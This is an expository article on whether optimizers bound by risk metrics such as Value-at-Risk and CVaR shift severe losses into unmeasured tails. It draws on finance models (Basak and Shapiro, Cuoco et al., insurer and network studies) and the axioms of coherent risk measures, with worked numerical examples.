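# Do optimizers constrained by risk metrics push harm into unmeasured tails?

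## What a risk limit measures, and what the question asks

A risk limit is a ceiling on a single number that summarizes how bad an uncertain outcome may be. Banks set such limits on trading losses, engineers on the chance that a structure or robot fails, and machine-learning researchers on the harm a system may cause while it earns reward. An optimizer, meaning any person, firm or program that searches for the best-scoring option, may choose any option that keeps the risk number under the ceiling. Because one number cannot describe a whole range of outcomes, two options with the same risk number may differ greatly in their worst results. The question is whether an optimizer under such a limit leaves severe harm in the part of the range that the number does not measure, or even makes that harm larger or more likely than it would have been with no limit.

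### Four kinds of limit

Let Z be the cost of one episode or period, such as a day of trading or one run of a robot, where higher is worse. The cost distribution gives the probability P(Z ≤ z) that the cost is at most z, for every level z. The tail fraction ε is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, that a metric singles out (1%, say), and d is the upper limit.

A quantile is a level that cost stays within with a given probability. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the quantile at 1 − ε:

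VaR(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε }

VaR is the cost level at which the worst ε of outcomes begins. With ε at 1%, cost exceeds VaR in at most 1% of cases.

Engineers more often write a chance constraint, P(Z > d) ≤ ε, which caps the probability that Z exceeds a set level d. This is equivalent to the limit VaR(Z) ≤ d. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, illustrated the equivalence with ten clusters of loans and 1,000 return scenarios. They maximized return under a 5% cap on the probability of a large loss and again under the matching VaR limit, and got the same portfolio.

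Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst ε of outcomes. Finance also calls it expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the two names refer to one quantity. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) gives it as the average of VaR over all tail fractions between 0 and ε. For optimization a different formula is handier, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved for continuous losses:

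CVaR(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / ε }

The value of t that achieves the minimum is VaR (the smallest such value, if there are several), so one calculation gives both VaR and CVaR. If the cost of each scenario is a convex function of the decision, then CVaR is also convex in the decision, which makes it much easier to minimize than VaR.

An expected-cost limit, E[Z] ≤ d, caps the average cost over all outcomes. In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit, and much of this work uses an expected-cost limit. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) developed learning algorithms that instead place either a chance constraint or a CVaR constraint on the agent's accumulated cost.

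The sources use different signs and symbols. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level such as 0.99, where *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a tail probability such as 0.01. Acerbi and Tasche work with profits, so low values are the bad outcomes.

### How often, but not by how much

A limit on VaR controls how often cost exceeds a level, but not by how much. If VaR at 1% is 10, the costs in the worst 1% could all be 11 or all be 11 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, called this a very serious shortcoming, because VaR gives "no handle on the extent of the losses" past the threshold.

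Under the current Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors check a bank's risk model against 250 observations and count the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded the VaR figure. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, with a capital multiplier of 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92, and ten or more put it in the red zone, with a multiplier of 2.00. This table doesn't account for the size of the losses, so on its own it would give a bank with four ruinous exceptions a lower multiplier than a bank with five trivial ones.

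Counting failures without weighing their severity is sometimes appropriate. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. If all failures are about equally bad, only their frequency matters. Sarykalin and colleagues add that estimates of VaR tend to be more stable because VaR does not depend on the very largest losses, which are the hardest to measure. Neither argument covers a case where some failures are a hundred times worse than others and the optimizer's choices affect which kind occurs.

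### A team with two hazards

Suppose a team can eliminate only one of two hazards. Hazard A has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 10, and hazard B has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

| | Guard against B (A remains) | Guard against A (B remains) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.4 | 5 |
| Chance that cost exceeds 5 | 4% | 0.5% |
| VaR, worst 1% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 500 |
| Largest possible cost | 10 | 1,000 |

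A team that minimizes expected cost guards against B. Suppose a supervisor then adds a rule that cost may exceed 5 in at most 1% of cases. Guarding against B breaks this rule because A occurs in 4% of cases, so the team must switch to guarding against A. The switch satisfies the rule, but it raises the expected cost from 0.4 to 5 and the chance of losing 1,000 from zero to one in 200.

CVaR ranks the plans the other way, giving 10 for the plan that leaves A in place and 500 for the plan that leaves B. With B unguarded, B strikes in only half of the worst 1% of cases. The other half cost nothing, so the average is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. Sarykalin and colleagues call this splitting an atom, where an atom is a single cost level with positive probability (here, a cost of zero). Looser definitions of CVaR give the wrong figure in such cases. Many texts define it as the average of all costs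 at or above VaR, which here is the average of all costs, because VaR is 0. That average is 5, so leaving B would look better than leaving A (5 against 10). The average of costs strictly above VaR is 1,000, which is too high.

The plan that leaves B in place satisfies the rule because B's probability of 0.5% is below the tail fraction of 1%. If B cost a million instead of 1,000, the plan's expected cost would be 5,000, but its VaR would still be 0 and it would still satisfy the rule. A rule of the same form that let cost exceed 100 in at most 0.1% of cases would exclude the plan. As the tail fraction shrinks past 0.5%, the plan's VaR jumps from 0 to 1,000, B's actual cost. Sarykalin and colleagues warn of such jumps and suggest calculating VaR at several levels to get an adequate view of the tail.

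### Tolerated, displaced and unseen harm

The worry about risk limits and tails runs together three claims, and each calls for its own comparison.

Tolerated harm is severe harm that lies beyond the cutoff and that the limit leaves in place. We judge it by comparing the optimizer with a careful agent that has the same resources but counts the full harm of every outcome. Displaced harm is severe harm that is larger or more likely than the same optimizer would have caused without the limit. Unseen harm is severe harm that the metric would count but that is missing from the samples used to estimate the metric. We judge it by comparing the estimated distribution with the true one.

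The team in the example displaced harm, because it would have guarded against B if the supervisor had not imposed the rule. Imagine a second team that cares only about its budget. Without the rule it guards against nothing, and its expected cost is 5.4. With the rule it guards against A, and its expected cost falls to 5. Hazard B stays at 0.5% in both cases, so the rule did some good for this team and left the larger danger unchanged. Yet under the rule both teams end up with the same plan, cost distribution and chance of disaster, so they cannot be distinguished by their outcomes under the limit alone.

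This makes displacement the harder claim to establish. It requires a control without the limit, which many comparisons of risk metrics lack. Sarykalin and colleagues, for instance, compare a portfolio that minimizes VaR with one that minimizes CVaR, which shows the effect of choosing one metric over the other but not what the investor would have done without either. Tolerated harm is easier to find but depends partly on a value judgment. An agent with a special aversion to catastrophe sets a stricter standard than a careful agent that minimizes expected cost.

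Harm can go unmeasured because it is missing from the data, and a better metric does not fix that. Suppose the team does not know the probabilities and estimates them from 100 past periods. There is a 61% chance that B never struck in those periods (0.995 to the power of 100). Leaving B in place would then have an estimated CVaR of 0. A would almost certainly have struck at least once, so leaving A in place would have an estimated CVaR of 10. A team that minimizes estimated CVaR would therefore guard against A, as it did under the VaR rule. The problem is much worse for rarer events. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

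Sarykalin and colleagues write that historical data often contain too little information about tails, and that without a good model of the tail "one should not count on CVaR." They also describe simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba in which CVaR and VaR estimates had similar errors when losses were close to normal, but CVaR did much worse for a fat-tailed portfolio of options. Sarykalin and colleagues consider the comparison somewhat unfair because VaR and CVaR at the same tail fraction measure different parts of the distribution. In one credit portfolio, for example, CVaR over the worst 5% equaled VaR at 1%. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) addresses the case where the tail fraction is close to zero. It uses importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often than they occur and then corrects for the extra draws. This requires a model that can already generate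 those outcomes.

### The argument for displacement

Economists have proved that displacement occurs for one kind of investor under a VaR limit. The general argument that an optimizer will push harm into the tail rests on four premises:

1. The metric ignores or underweights some outcomes.
2. Leaving harm in those outcomes saves resources or earns reward.
3. The optimizer can shape what happens there.
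4. Nothing else penalizes the harm.

The premise that a risk metric ignores some outcomes is true of VaR by definition, but true of CVaR only to a degree. CVaR averages all outcomes in the worst ε, so a very rare outcome changes it only a little. If all other outcomes have zero loss, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100,000 gives a CVaR over the worst 1% of just 100, well below a limit of 500. Unlike VaR, CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four consistency axioms, but coherence does not determine how much weight the far tail should get.

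Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that choosing an action by VaR is equivalent to planning for the worst case inside a set of possible states that can be chosen freely as long as its probability is at least 1 − ε. Stated in costs rather than Simeone's utilities, an action's VaR is the smallest worst-case cost that any such set can give. If a team guards against A, the set can leave out every state in which B strikes, since those states make up only 0.5%, and the worst-case cost is then 0. If a team guards against B, the set can still leave out at most 1%, but A strikes in 4%, so the worst-case cost is 10. The neglected states therefore depend on the plan rather than being fixed in advance, and the optimizer picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost once they are left out.

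Whether neglecting the tail is profitable depends on the setting. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of selling "naked" options far out of the money. These contracts pay the buyer only after a very large market move, and the seller has no holding that would offset the payout. The seller collects a premium and usually pays nothing, but occasionally takes an enormous loss that VaR may not register at all. Displacement in the strict sense also requires that the limit change the decision, as it does when it pulls the team's only guard away from B to deal with A. The budget-minded team also saved money by leaving B alone, but it would have done so without the limit.

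The premise about shaping outcomes fails when losses follow a normal distribution, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the whole tail. At a tail fraction of 1%, VaR is the mean plus about 2.33 standard deviations and CVaR is the mean plus about 2.67, so no change to a portfolio can lower one and raise the other while expected return stays fixed. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in their 1999 paper that, when losses are normal and the required return is binding, minimizing VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. An optimizer limited to such portfolios can still leave harm in the tail, but it cannot get a better cutoff by accepting a worse tail. Options make that exchange possible because they let a trader accept a large loss in rare conditions in return for a small gain in ordinary ones. How much an optimizer can control its own tail is therefore an empirical question,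 and the answer for a bond fund may not hold for a learning agent.

The premise most open to outside influence is that nothing else penalizes the harm. In an example from Sarykalin and colleagues, VaR suits a trader well because the trader does not pay large losses out of pocket and, if fired, may find work elsewhere. The company's owner has to cover the losses and will probably prefer CVaR. The two could choose quite different portfolios under the same limit.

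In the example with two hazards, the first team had a reason to avoid B, because its objective was expected cost and B added heavily to it. But the rule permitted only one plan, so this reason could not affect the team's choice. A penalty in the objective can prevent displacement only when the limit permits more than one plan. If the supervisor had also required an expected cost of no more than 1, neither plan would have passed, and the team would have had to ask for a second guard or a different rule.

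## Why a limit on a quantile can make the worst losses larger

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro proved that a VaR limit can displace harm for a single investor in an idealized market. They compared an investor who must meet a VaR limit with one who has the same tastes, starting wealth and opportunities but no limit. The second investor is the control needed to show that the limit displaces harm. Whenever the limit changes the first investor's plans, that investor finishes with less than the control in the worst states of the market.

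### The investor's problem

The investor starts with wealth W₀, trades continuously in a bond and several stocks, and cares only about wealth W on a fixed date, the horizon. Low wealth is the bad outcome, so the cost is W₀ − W. Utility u(W) rises with wealth, but each extra unit of wealth adds less than the one before, which makes the investor risk-averse. Near zero wealth, an extra unit becomes so valuable that the investor keeps some wealth in every state.

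A state is one way the market might turn out by the horizon. The model assumes that investors can buy, or build by trading, a claim that pays only in a chosen state. The state price density ξ is today's price of one unit of wealth in a given state, divided by that state's probability. If a state has a probability of 1% and ξ is 5.5, a claim that pays 1 in that state costs 0.055. Wealth in a bad state is expensive relative to the state's probability because wealth is scarce there. In the market equilibrium that Basak and Shapiro derive, ξ rises as the economy's output falls, so a high ξ marks a bad state.

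The investor chooses how much wealth to have in each state:

maximize E[u(W)]

subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

The condition on E[ξW] is the budget, and the condition on P(W ≥ F) is the VaR limit, with floor F and tail fraction α. Setting α to 1 removes the limit, while setting it to 0 requires the investor to stay at or above the floor in every state, which is called portfolio insurance.

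### Three regions

With no limit, the investor buys wealth W in each state until the utility of one more unit, u′(W), is proportional to its price, ξ. So u′(W) = yξ, or W = I(yξ), where I is the inverse of u′ and the constant y is set so that the investor spends the whole budget. Wealth declines smoothly from the cheap, good states to the expensive, bad ones.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the best plan under the VaR limit:

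- W = I(yξ) in good states, where ξ is below u′(F)/y
- W = F in intermediate states, where ξ is between u′(F)/y and a higher cutoff ξ̄
- W = I(yξ) in bad states, where ξ is at or above ξ̄

The cutoff satisfies P(ξ > ξ̄) = α, so the total probability of the bad states is exactly the probability of failure that the limit allows. In the intermediate states, where wealth would have fallen below the floor F without the limit, the investor now holds exactly F. In the bad states the investor has no protection, and wealth drops abruptly from F to a much lower level.

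In the proof, the limit acts as a fixed bonus for reaching the floor, F. In each state the investor can either keep the wealth that would be best without the bonus or top it up to F and collect the bonus. The bonus is the same in every state, but the top-up costs more as ξ rises, because each unit of wealth is more expensive and the investor would otherwise hold fewer units. Beyond ξ̄, the top-up costs more than the bonus is worth. Getting closer to the floor earns no bonus, so an investor who will miss it has no reason to reduce the shortfall.

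The investor must take the money for the top-ups from other states. This raises the constant y above its value for the control, which lowers wealth in every state where the investor isn't at the floor. Most of the money comes from the good states, but some comes from the bad ones. The argument doesn't require a special form of utility. Because ξ̄ depends only on α and the distribution of prices, all investors with the same α leave the same bad states unprotected, whatever their tastes or wealth.

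Basak and Shapiro also describe the plan as a combination of options. Apart from an adjustment to starting wealth, it is portfolio insurance plus a short position in binary options that pay out only if the market ends in a bad state. The investor in effect insures everything and then sells the crash coverage, much like the trader who sells options far out of the money.

### An example with three states

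Suppose starting wealth is 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth, and the floor is 0.9. This investor spends the same amount per unit of probability on every state where the limit doesn't bind, so wealth in those states is a constant divided by ξ.

| | Good state | Middle state | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Price per unit of probability (ξ) | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
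| Wealth with no limit | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.182 |
| Wealth with P(W ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.99 | 1.095 | 0.90 | 0.159 |
| Wealth with the floor in every state | 1.039 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With no limit, the investor spends 0.09 on the middle state. Holding 0.90 there costs 0.09 × 2.5 × 0.90 = 0.2025. That leaves 0.7975 for the good and worst states, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, so spending per unit of probability falls from 1 to 0.876. Wealth in both states therefore falls by 12%.

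The investor leaves the worst state below the floor because reaching the floor costs more there than in other states of equal probability. If the middle state is divided into nine states with a probability of 1% each, the investor can leave any single 1% state below the floor. Reaching the floor costs 0.0225 in any one of the nine and 0.0495 in the worst state. An investor who protected the worst state and left one of the nine below the floor would have 1.058 in the good state instead of 1.095, and lower expected utility overall.

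The limit raises the investor's final wealth by 0.50 in the middle state and lowers it by about 0.022 in the worst state. Weighted by probability, the gain is about 200 times the loss. The average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes falls from 0.62 to 0.17, while the average over the worst 1% rises from 0.818 to 0.841. Judged by total losses across all the bad states, the limit is a success, but it reduces the investor's average final wealth from 1.163 to 1.069.

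The limit lowers wealth in the worst state only from 0.182 to 0.159, but this small loss can still matter if falling below some level in between causes serious harm. Suppose the investor's lenders would be ruined if wealth fell below 0.17. With the limit, this would happen once in 100 periods instead of never. The limit therefore does shift harm into the worst state in this example, but how bad that is depends on what happens when wealth is that low.

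### How much larger the worst losses become

The paper's baseline case has many states instead of three. The investor has log utility and a one-year horizon, the floor is 90% of starting wealth and α is 1%. The interest rate is 5%, and the market price of risk, the extra return that investors earn per unit of volatility, is 0.4. With no limit, this investor would borrow to put 160% of wealth into stocks. Proposition 1 then gives these probabilities:

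| Chance that final wealth is below | No limit | VaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of starting wealth | 28% | 1% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 40% | 0.45% | 0.98% |
| 25% | 0.0075% | 0.022% |

The two columns cross at about 45% of starting wealth, which is a loss of about 55%. The limit lowers the chance of losing more than any given amount between 10% and 55% of starting wealth, and raises the chance of losing more than any larger amount. Losses under 10% also become more common, because the protection is funded mostly by giving up wealth in the good states. The chance of losing more than 5% rises from about 33% to about 43%. The chance of losing three quarters of one's wealth triples, from about 1 in 13,300 to about 1 in 4,400. Because the limit cuts wealth by about 11% in every bad state, the ratio of the two probabilities keeps growing further out in the tail, even as both become tiny. CVaR over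 the worst 1% rises less, from about 60% of starting wealth to about 65%.

Proposition 2 is the paper's general result on such losses. It assumes constant relative risk aversion (a family of utility functions that includes the logarithm), a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk. Under these assumptions, the expected extreme loss is at least as large with the VaR limit as without it. This holds for both a simple expectation and one that weights each state by its price.

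The paper uses two wealth thresholds, the floor F and a lower level where the unprotected states begin (about 40% of starting wealth in the baseline case). Proposition 2 counts only the shortfall below the lower level, and by that measure the limit more than doubles the expected extreme loss. However, the limit cuts the expected shortfall below the floor from 5.1% of starting wealth to 0.5%, because it eliminates nearly all the moderate losses. The proposition therefore proves that harm moves into the far tail, but not that total harm grows.

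Basak and Shapiro also compare losses in the bad states alone, measured from the floor. In the cases they calculated, the present value of these losses was 1% to 10% higher with the limit than without it, so the displacement is small by this measure.

### Larger bets on the way down

To carry out the plan, the investor sometimes has to trade more riskily than the control. While the market does well, the investor holds fewer stocks than the control, as a portfolio insurer would. As conditions worsen and ξ approaches the cutoff, a small further move will determine whether the investor finishes with 90% of starting wealth or 40%. The investor needs a large position in stocks for such a small move to make that much difference. If conditions get much worse, the floor is out of reach and the investor returns to the control's strategy.

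Basak and Shapiro prove that this overexposure occurs in some states whenever the limit binds. In the baseline case, halfway through the year, the investor's exposure must rise above the control's at some ξ between 1.46 and 2.38. At ξ = 2, the formula in Proposition 3 gives a share of wealth in stocks about 15% larger than the control's. A smaller α, a higher floor or less remaining time increases the departure from the control.

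### Limiting expected losses instead

The paper's alternative is to cap the expected size of the shortfall:

E[ξ × max(F − W, 0)] ≤ c

This is the present value of all shortfalls below the floor, and c is the cap. Unlike CVaR, it measures losses from a fixed floor. Any wealth the investor adds below the floor now helps to meet the limit, even if the total stays below F. The investor therefore buys partial protection in the bad states and, as Proposition 4 shows, ends up in those states with at least as much as the control. With constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk, the investor's exposure to stocks also never exceeds the control's.

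In the three-state example, the VaR limit leaves a shortfall with a present value of 0.0407, all of it in the worst state. If a supervisor sets c to that amount and drops the VaR limit, the investor chooses wealth of 1.095 in the good state, 0.845 in the middle state and 0.384 in the worst. Compared with the plan under the VaR limit, wealth is unchanged in the good state, 0.055 lower in the middle state and more than twice as high in the worst. Yet this plan would badly fail the VaR limit, because wealth is below 0.9 in 10% of cases.

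Basak and Shapiro compared the two limits by dividing the present value of losses in the bad states under the VaR limit by the same figure under the expected-loss limit. They varied risk aversion, the horizon, α and c, and got 81 ratios between 101% and 1,605%. They describe 200% to 1,000% as the range for many realistic cases. The ratio was 192% for log utility, a three-month horizon, an α of 5% and a cap of 1% of starting wealth.

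Part of this gap arises because some of the caps are stricter than the VaR limits beside them. With log utility and a three-month horizon, the VaR investor's losses in the bad states have a present value of 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7% of starting wealth when α is 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Comparing each with the nearest cap in the table (0.5%, 1% and 2%) gives ratios of 196%, 157% and 131%. The expected-loss limit still does better in the bad states, but the largest ratios overstate its advantage. Most of that advantage comes from reducing losses below those of an investor with no limit, since the VaR limit made losses at most a tenth larger than that investor's.

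### Recomputing the limit during trading

Basak and Shapiro's investor has to satisfy the limit only once, using probabilities calculated at the start of the year. Suppose that after six months ξ has risen to 2. The investor now has a 27% chance of finishing below the floor. This doesn't breach the limit, because the limit covers the year as a whole and the chance of getting into such a position was small at the start. A supervisor who recalculated the probability at that point would find it far above 1%.

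The result reverses when the VaR limit is recalculated throughout trading using current information. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) modelled such a limit in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* and found that the trader's risk exposure is always lower than it would be without a limit, and that extreme losses are less likely. They argued that the earlier findings came from models that were either static or dynamically inconsistent.

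Continuously moving prices help to explain the reversal. Over a short period, a portfolio with fixed proportions of stocks and bonds has returns close to a normal distribution, so a cap on VaR effectively caps the size of the risky position. The one-off limit allowed a year-long plan that limited losses in most states but left very large ones in a few. A trader who has to pass the test again every day can't carry out that plan. The daily test would give weaker protection if the trader sold crash options, because even a one-day VaR could miss the losses on them.

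How often the limit applies therefore matters a great deal, but repeating it doesn't by itself determine whether the worst losses grow. Basak and Shapiro write that they also studied a VaR limit that applies repeatedly over time, and that the best plan keeps its structure, though they did not publish the details. Their finding is compatible with that of Cuoco and colleagues if the investor in Basak and Shapiro's version can still trade freely between test dates. With a yearly test repeated ten times, the investor has a year before each test to build a position that loses heavily in the worst outcomes, while a test that runs throughout trading leaves no such interval. Banks calculate VaR daily, so their practice is closer to the model of Cuoco and colleagues, at least for a trading desk's limits.

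### Prices that jump

Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move continuously. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) adds crashes, in which the stock price falls at once by a fixed percentage, and lets the investor trade an option to manage that risk. Protection against crashes costs more than their frequency alone would justify. The investor protects a wider range of states when this premium is larger, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that jump risk eases the problem.

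Their evidence for this is the investor's wealth at the middle of the period, which exceeds the control's in more of the bad states when the premium is larger. Final wealth shows the opposite. With log utility, wealth in the unprotected states equals the control's divided by the constant y. The paper reports a y of 1.12 when the market charges for jumps at their true frequency, 1.22 when it prices them as though they were 1.5 times as frequent, and 1.34 when it prices them as though they were twice as frequent. Final wealth in the worst 1% of states is therefore about 11%, 18% and 25% below the control's. By this measure, the displacement more than doubles as the premium rises, because the intermediate states become more expensive to insure and the investor still pays for part of that insurance by giving up wealth in the bad states.

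Zhang and colleagues also warn against ignoring jumps altogether. An investor who takes the cutoff ξ̄ = 2.23 from the model without jumps will leave too many states unprotected if jumps do occur. When the market prices jumps at twice their true frequency of one a year, the probability beyond that cutoff is about 7.5%, not 1%, so the plan breaks the limit while the investor believes it complies. This error comes from the model used to calculate the metric, and it would arise even if the limit created no incentive to neglect the tail.

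### An insurer run for its owners

The displacement described so far requires the control to have some wealth in the worst states for the limit to take away. An investor who bears every loss keeps some wealth there. The owners of a company with limited liability may not want to, because the value of their stake cannot fall below zero and others bear the remaining losses.

Nguyen and Stadje studied a life insurer of this kind in *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018). Its policyholders receive a guaranteed payment plus a share of any large surplus, and its owners keep what remains. If the insurer's assets fall short of the guarantee, the policyholders take all of them and the owners get nothing. Without regulation, an insurer that maximizes its owners' utility therefore plans to have no assets in the worst states, since this frees money for states in which the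 owners get paid.

Here a VaR limit has the opposite effect. It requires the insurer to meet the guarantee in more states, so assets end at zero in fewer of them. Without the limit, the owners' strategy already leaves no assets in the worst states, so the insurer funds the additional protection by accepting lower assets in prosperous states. In the paper's numerical examples, the limit makes policyholders better off. The benefit is larger when policyholders have contributed a larger share of the funds, which is when the unregulated insurer takes the most risk.

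Even with the limit, wealth falls to zero in the worst states. Nguyen and Stadje also consider an insurer that must keep a minimum amount of capital in every state. That rule prevents wealth from reaching zero, but it lowers wealth considerably in prosperous states, and policyholders sometimes prefer the VaR limit if the guaranteed minimum is low. Comparing the insurer with Basak and Shapiro's investor shows that the same limit can shift harm into the worst states or reduce it, depending on how much weight the optimizer gave those states without the limit.

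### Many investors in one market

One investor's trades barely affect prices, but many investors under the same rule can move the market, and they tend to move it together because everyone with the same α neglects the same states. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, where some investors have a VaR limit, stock prices are less volatile than usual in good times and more volatile in bad times. The extra volatility comes from the large bets investors make as the bad states approach. Basak and Shapiro suggested this might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998.

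Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), reached a more favorable conclusion with a model similar to Basak and Shapiro's. In Basak and Shapiro's model, all regulated investors drop the limit on the same date, which makes prices jump. Berkelaar and colleagues considered this unrealistic and had the limit expire at the investors' planning horizon instead. They based dividend growth and volatility on American stock data from 1980 to 1999 and placed half of the investors under a VaR limit. In most cases, stock returns were less volatile and large market losses were less likely than in a market without limits.

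Extreme market losses became more likely in three cases. With a floor at 95% of starting wealth and a loose limit (an α of 5%), market returns below −25% became more likely. With an α of 1% but a very high floor, at 99% of starting wealth, returns below −30% became more likely. Extreme losses also became more likely when investors placed more weight on consuming their wealth during the period, because they had more trouble staying above the floor and took larger risks after losses.

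For the market as a whole, the effect usually disappears or reverses, though it returns under certain settings. Individual investors in the same model still finish below the control in the bad states. The market result differs because limited investors hold fewer stocks in most states, which steadies prices for everyone, and their bets destabilize prices only when conditions are already poor. Both market models also require investors to meet the limit at a single date, the feature that Cuoco and colleagues challenged.

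### Institutions that own shares in one another

*Risk-taking in financial networks* (Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan, 2025) examines banks and other institutions that hold one another's shares. Each institution divides its money between a safe asset and a risky one, and maximizes its expected value to shareholders while keeping its probability of default at or below a set level. A rare and severe shock hits one institution at a time. Its shares in the healthy institutions cushion the loss, so each institution can take more risk without raising its probability of default.

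If the shock stays local, larger shareholdings between institutions lead all of them to take more risk. If the shock also lowers returns elsewhere in the system, average risk-taking still rises. For the two shock distributions analyzed, the expected shortfall given default, which is the average debt a failed institution cannot repay, rises in the same way. The network therefore raises creditors' losses while every institution still meets its limit exactly.

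In one of their numerical examples, average expected shortfall is only about 0.24% higher when every institution holds shares in every other than when all the links run through a single central institution. The shareholdings are tiny, at one unit for every 1,000 units of outside equity, so the example gives little indication of how large the effect might be in a real financial system. The model also leaves out contagion, in which one institution's default causes another's. The authors expect contagion to have the opposite effect, since an institution exposed to its neighbors' failures would have to take less risk of its own to keep its default probability at the set level.

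In this network, the limit tolerates some harm rather than displacing it. The institutions are risk-neutral and have limited liability, so without the limit they would put everything into the risky asset if the shock were rare enough. The limit reduces their risk-taking, but the network partly reverses that reduction. Larger shareholdings increase creditors' losses in a default, but the increase comes from the links between institutions, and removing the limit would make the losses worse.

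## What makes a risk measure coherent

Basak and Shapiro objected to how investors behave under a VaR limit. An earlier and better-known objection is that the VaR of two risks held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a risk measure should have and called a measure coherent if it has all four. CVaR is coherent, but VaR lacks the property that rules out this problem with combined risks. Coherence is a common argument for replacing VaR with CVaR, so it matters whether coherence also protects against losses in the far tail.

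### The four axioms

Let X and Y be the costs of two activities and ρ(X) the risk number of X. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, treat ρ(X) as a capital requirement: the smallest amount of money that would make the position acceptable to a supervisor. Stated for costs, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)
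- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for every constant m
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

The monotonicity axiom requires that if one activity's loss is never greater than another's, its risk number can't be higher. The standard deviation violates this axiom. A guaranteed loss of 5 has a standard deviation of 0, while a loss that could be either 0 or 4 has a positive one, even though it is always smaller.

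Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed cost of m raises the risk measure by m, and adding m in cash lowers it by m. Risk is therefore in the same units as cost, and ρ(X) can be read as the capital a firm needs to set aside, because setting it aside reduces the remaining risk to ρ(X) − ρ(X) = 0.

Positive homogeneity makes risk proportional to the size of a position. Two copies of the same loan default together, so the second copy adds no diversification and the risk doubles. The axiom also means that switching from dollars to cents multiplies every risk number by 100 without changing their ranking.

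Subadditivity means that combining risks should not create additional risk. It also lets a supervisor limit a firm's total risk by limiting the risk of each part. If each of ten trading desks keeps its risk at or below 5, the firm's total is at most 50. Without subadditivity, the firm could exceed 50 even if every desk complied, and a company might lower its capital requirement by splitting itself in two on paper.

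### Large positions and uncertain cash

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, pointed out that a very large position may be harder to sell, so that risk grows faster than size. They replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1

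Under a convex risk measure, the risk of a mixture of two activities is at most the weighted average of their risks, but doubling an activity may more than double its risk. If a measure is monotone and translation invariant, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third.

Föllmer and Weber add that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position remains acceptable however much a firm scales it up, which they consider questionable. For example, a bet might gain 1 except for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 900. The loss makes up one thousandth of the worst 1% of cases, so CVaR is 0.001 × 900 − 0.999 × 1 = −0.099. A supervisor who accepts every position with a CVaR of 0 or less would accept this bet, even at a million times the size, with a possible loss of 900 million. VaR has the same defect because it is also positively homogeneous. Economists have proved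 that a CVaR limit has no effect on some traders.

El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object to translation invariance because a firm sets aside reserves today against costs it will face later. They argue that money today and money at a future date are not equivalent when interest rates are uncertain. Discounting the future cost before measuring its risk mixes the risk of the position with the risk of the discount rate. Their weaker axiom requires only that an extra unit of cash at the future date lower today's capital requirement by no more than one unit. Arduca and Munari (2021), in *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets*, give up translation invariance because a firm that invests its capital in traded securities may face transaction costs and restrictions on what it can hold.

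Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit also breaks this axiom, though it satisfies the other three. Extra cash reduces the shortfall only in states where there is one, so adding a unit of cash usually lowers the measure by less than one unit. Basak and Shapiro considered this harmless because they were limiting an investor's total position, not working out how much cash to add to it. They wrote that monotonicity is the only critical property for setting such a limit. Their measure is the price of a put option, a contract that would pay the shortfall below the floor. El Karoui and Ravanelli use a put option's price as an example of a measure that satisfies their weaker axiom.

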